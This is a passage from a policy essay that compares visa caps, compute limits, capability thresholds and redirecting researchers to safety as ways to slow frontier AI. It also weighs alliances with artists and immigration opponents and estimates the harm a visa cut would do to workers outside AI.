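Governments could do something similar by waiving visa fees for foreigners who take safety jobs, or by funding doctorates in fields that compete with AI for the same students. Paying 500 safety researchers $300,000 each would cost $150 million a year, about 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025. Frontier companies could offer more than these grants to the people they most wanted, so the effect on capability research would be small. The extra safety research would still be useful, provided the researchers had access to recent models.

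To tax or redirect AI researchers, officials would have to define AI work, which is hard because the same work can serve several purposes. An engineer who makes models run twice as fast lowers prices for customers and the cost of both capability experiments and safety tests. A definition based on job titles would let employers decide who counts. One that covered everyone employed by an AI company would include lawyers and safety teams but miss contractors. Officials could instead count anyone able to start large jobs on a company's research computers, since the computers keep records. This is the most workable of the three definitions, but a government that could see those records might as well limit the computing directly.

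The table compares the options. "By design" means that the limit lifts when safety improves.

| Measure | Binds the frontier? | Spares safety research? | Can outsiders check? | Reversible? | Main harm or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General visa cap or fee | Weakly | No | Easily | Yes, but not the careers it diverted | Other skilled workers and employers |
| Chip and compute limits | Strongly, if updated | If officials reserve chips | Fairly well | Yes, with some risk of overhang | Government control of computing |
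| Capability thresholds | Strongly, if tests are honest | Mostly | Only from inside | By design | Large companies shape the rules |
| Perplexity limit | Pretraining only | Mostly | With a shared test | By design | Antitrust suits, if voluntary |
| Plan A | Strongly, if both sides join | Yes | For most chips | Yes, but either side could then race | Two governments hold the switches |
| Legal ban | Strongly, in one country | On existing models | With inspectors | By a new law | Loss of useful AI |
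| Moving researchers to safety | Slightly | Adds to it | With difficulty | At once | Very little |

Capability thresholds, backed by chip records and inspectors, do best on these tests. They target dangerous systems and can end when the danger passes. The best argument for labour restrictions is that a president can impose them quickly, by changing visa rules without a treaty or a new regulator. But this advantage is smaller than it looks, because the courts have blocked the $100,000 fee for months.

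### Allies with other reasons

A weak measure might still be worth supporting if it had powerful backers. Many people dislike AI or immigration for reasons unrelated to extinction, and campaigners could ally with them.

Barnett argued against such alliances in late 2022, when digital artists were protesting against AI art and some reportedly wanted to hire a lobbyist to tighten copyright law. He was then sympathetic to many of Grace's arguments for slowing AI, but he objected that AI depends on computing power, data and algorithms, and that blocking one leaves the others free to advance. The choice of what to block also affects the kind of AI that gets built. If copyright law confined companies to public-domain works, their models might sound like people from 95 years ago, and alignment researchers might lose data they needed. A bad law can also be hard to replace, and backing a law for reasons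 you don't share is a little dishonest.

A reader who had organised climate protests replied that Barnett hadn't asked the artists what they would accept, and that campaigners could show them a better policy and work with whoever agreed. The reader thought the movement would grow anyway, and would lead to worse laws if people who understood AI stayed away. The reader added that climate scientists and activists had wasted years by keeping apart.

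The reply is persuasive for artists, who might accept a well-designed AI law that also protected their income. It is much weaker for visas, because someone who wants fewer immigrants gains nothing from a rule that exempts safety researchers or moves engineers between teams, so there is little to bargain over.

Barnett conceded that a badly designed rule might be a sensible act of desperation if very powerful AI was less than five years away. Many people at the frontier of AI now think it is that close, but a visa cap would work too slowly to help much in that time.

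### Harm outside AI

Most people who would lose out from a visa cut have no connection to frontier AI. Anthropic's 219 H-1B approvals came over six fiscal years in which the cap allowed 510,000 new visas. Other frontier companies hire foreigners too, but even if one new visa in 100 went to a frontier researcher, halving the cap would keep out about 42,000 other people a year along with 425 researchers.

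The people refused bear much of the cost. If each would have earned $50,000 a year more in the United States than elsewhere, one year's refusals would cost them about $2.1 billion a year in total income. Their would-be employers, colleagues and customers also lose.

Because the lottery now favours better-paid candidates, a smaller cap would also hit young biologists and teachers harder than frontier engineers on $500,000.
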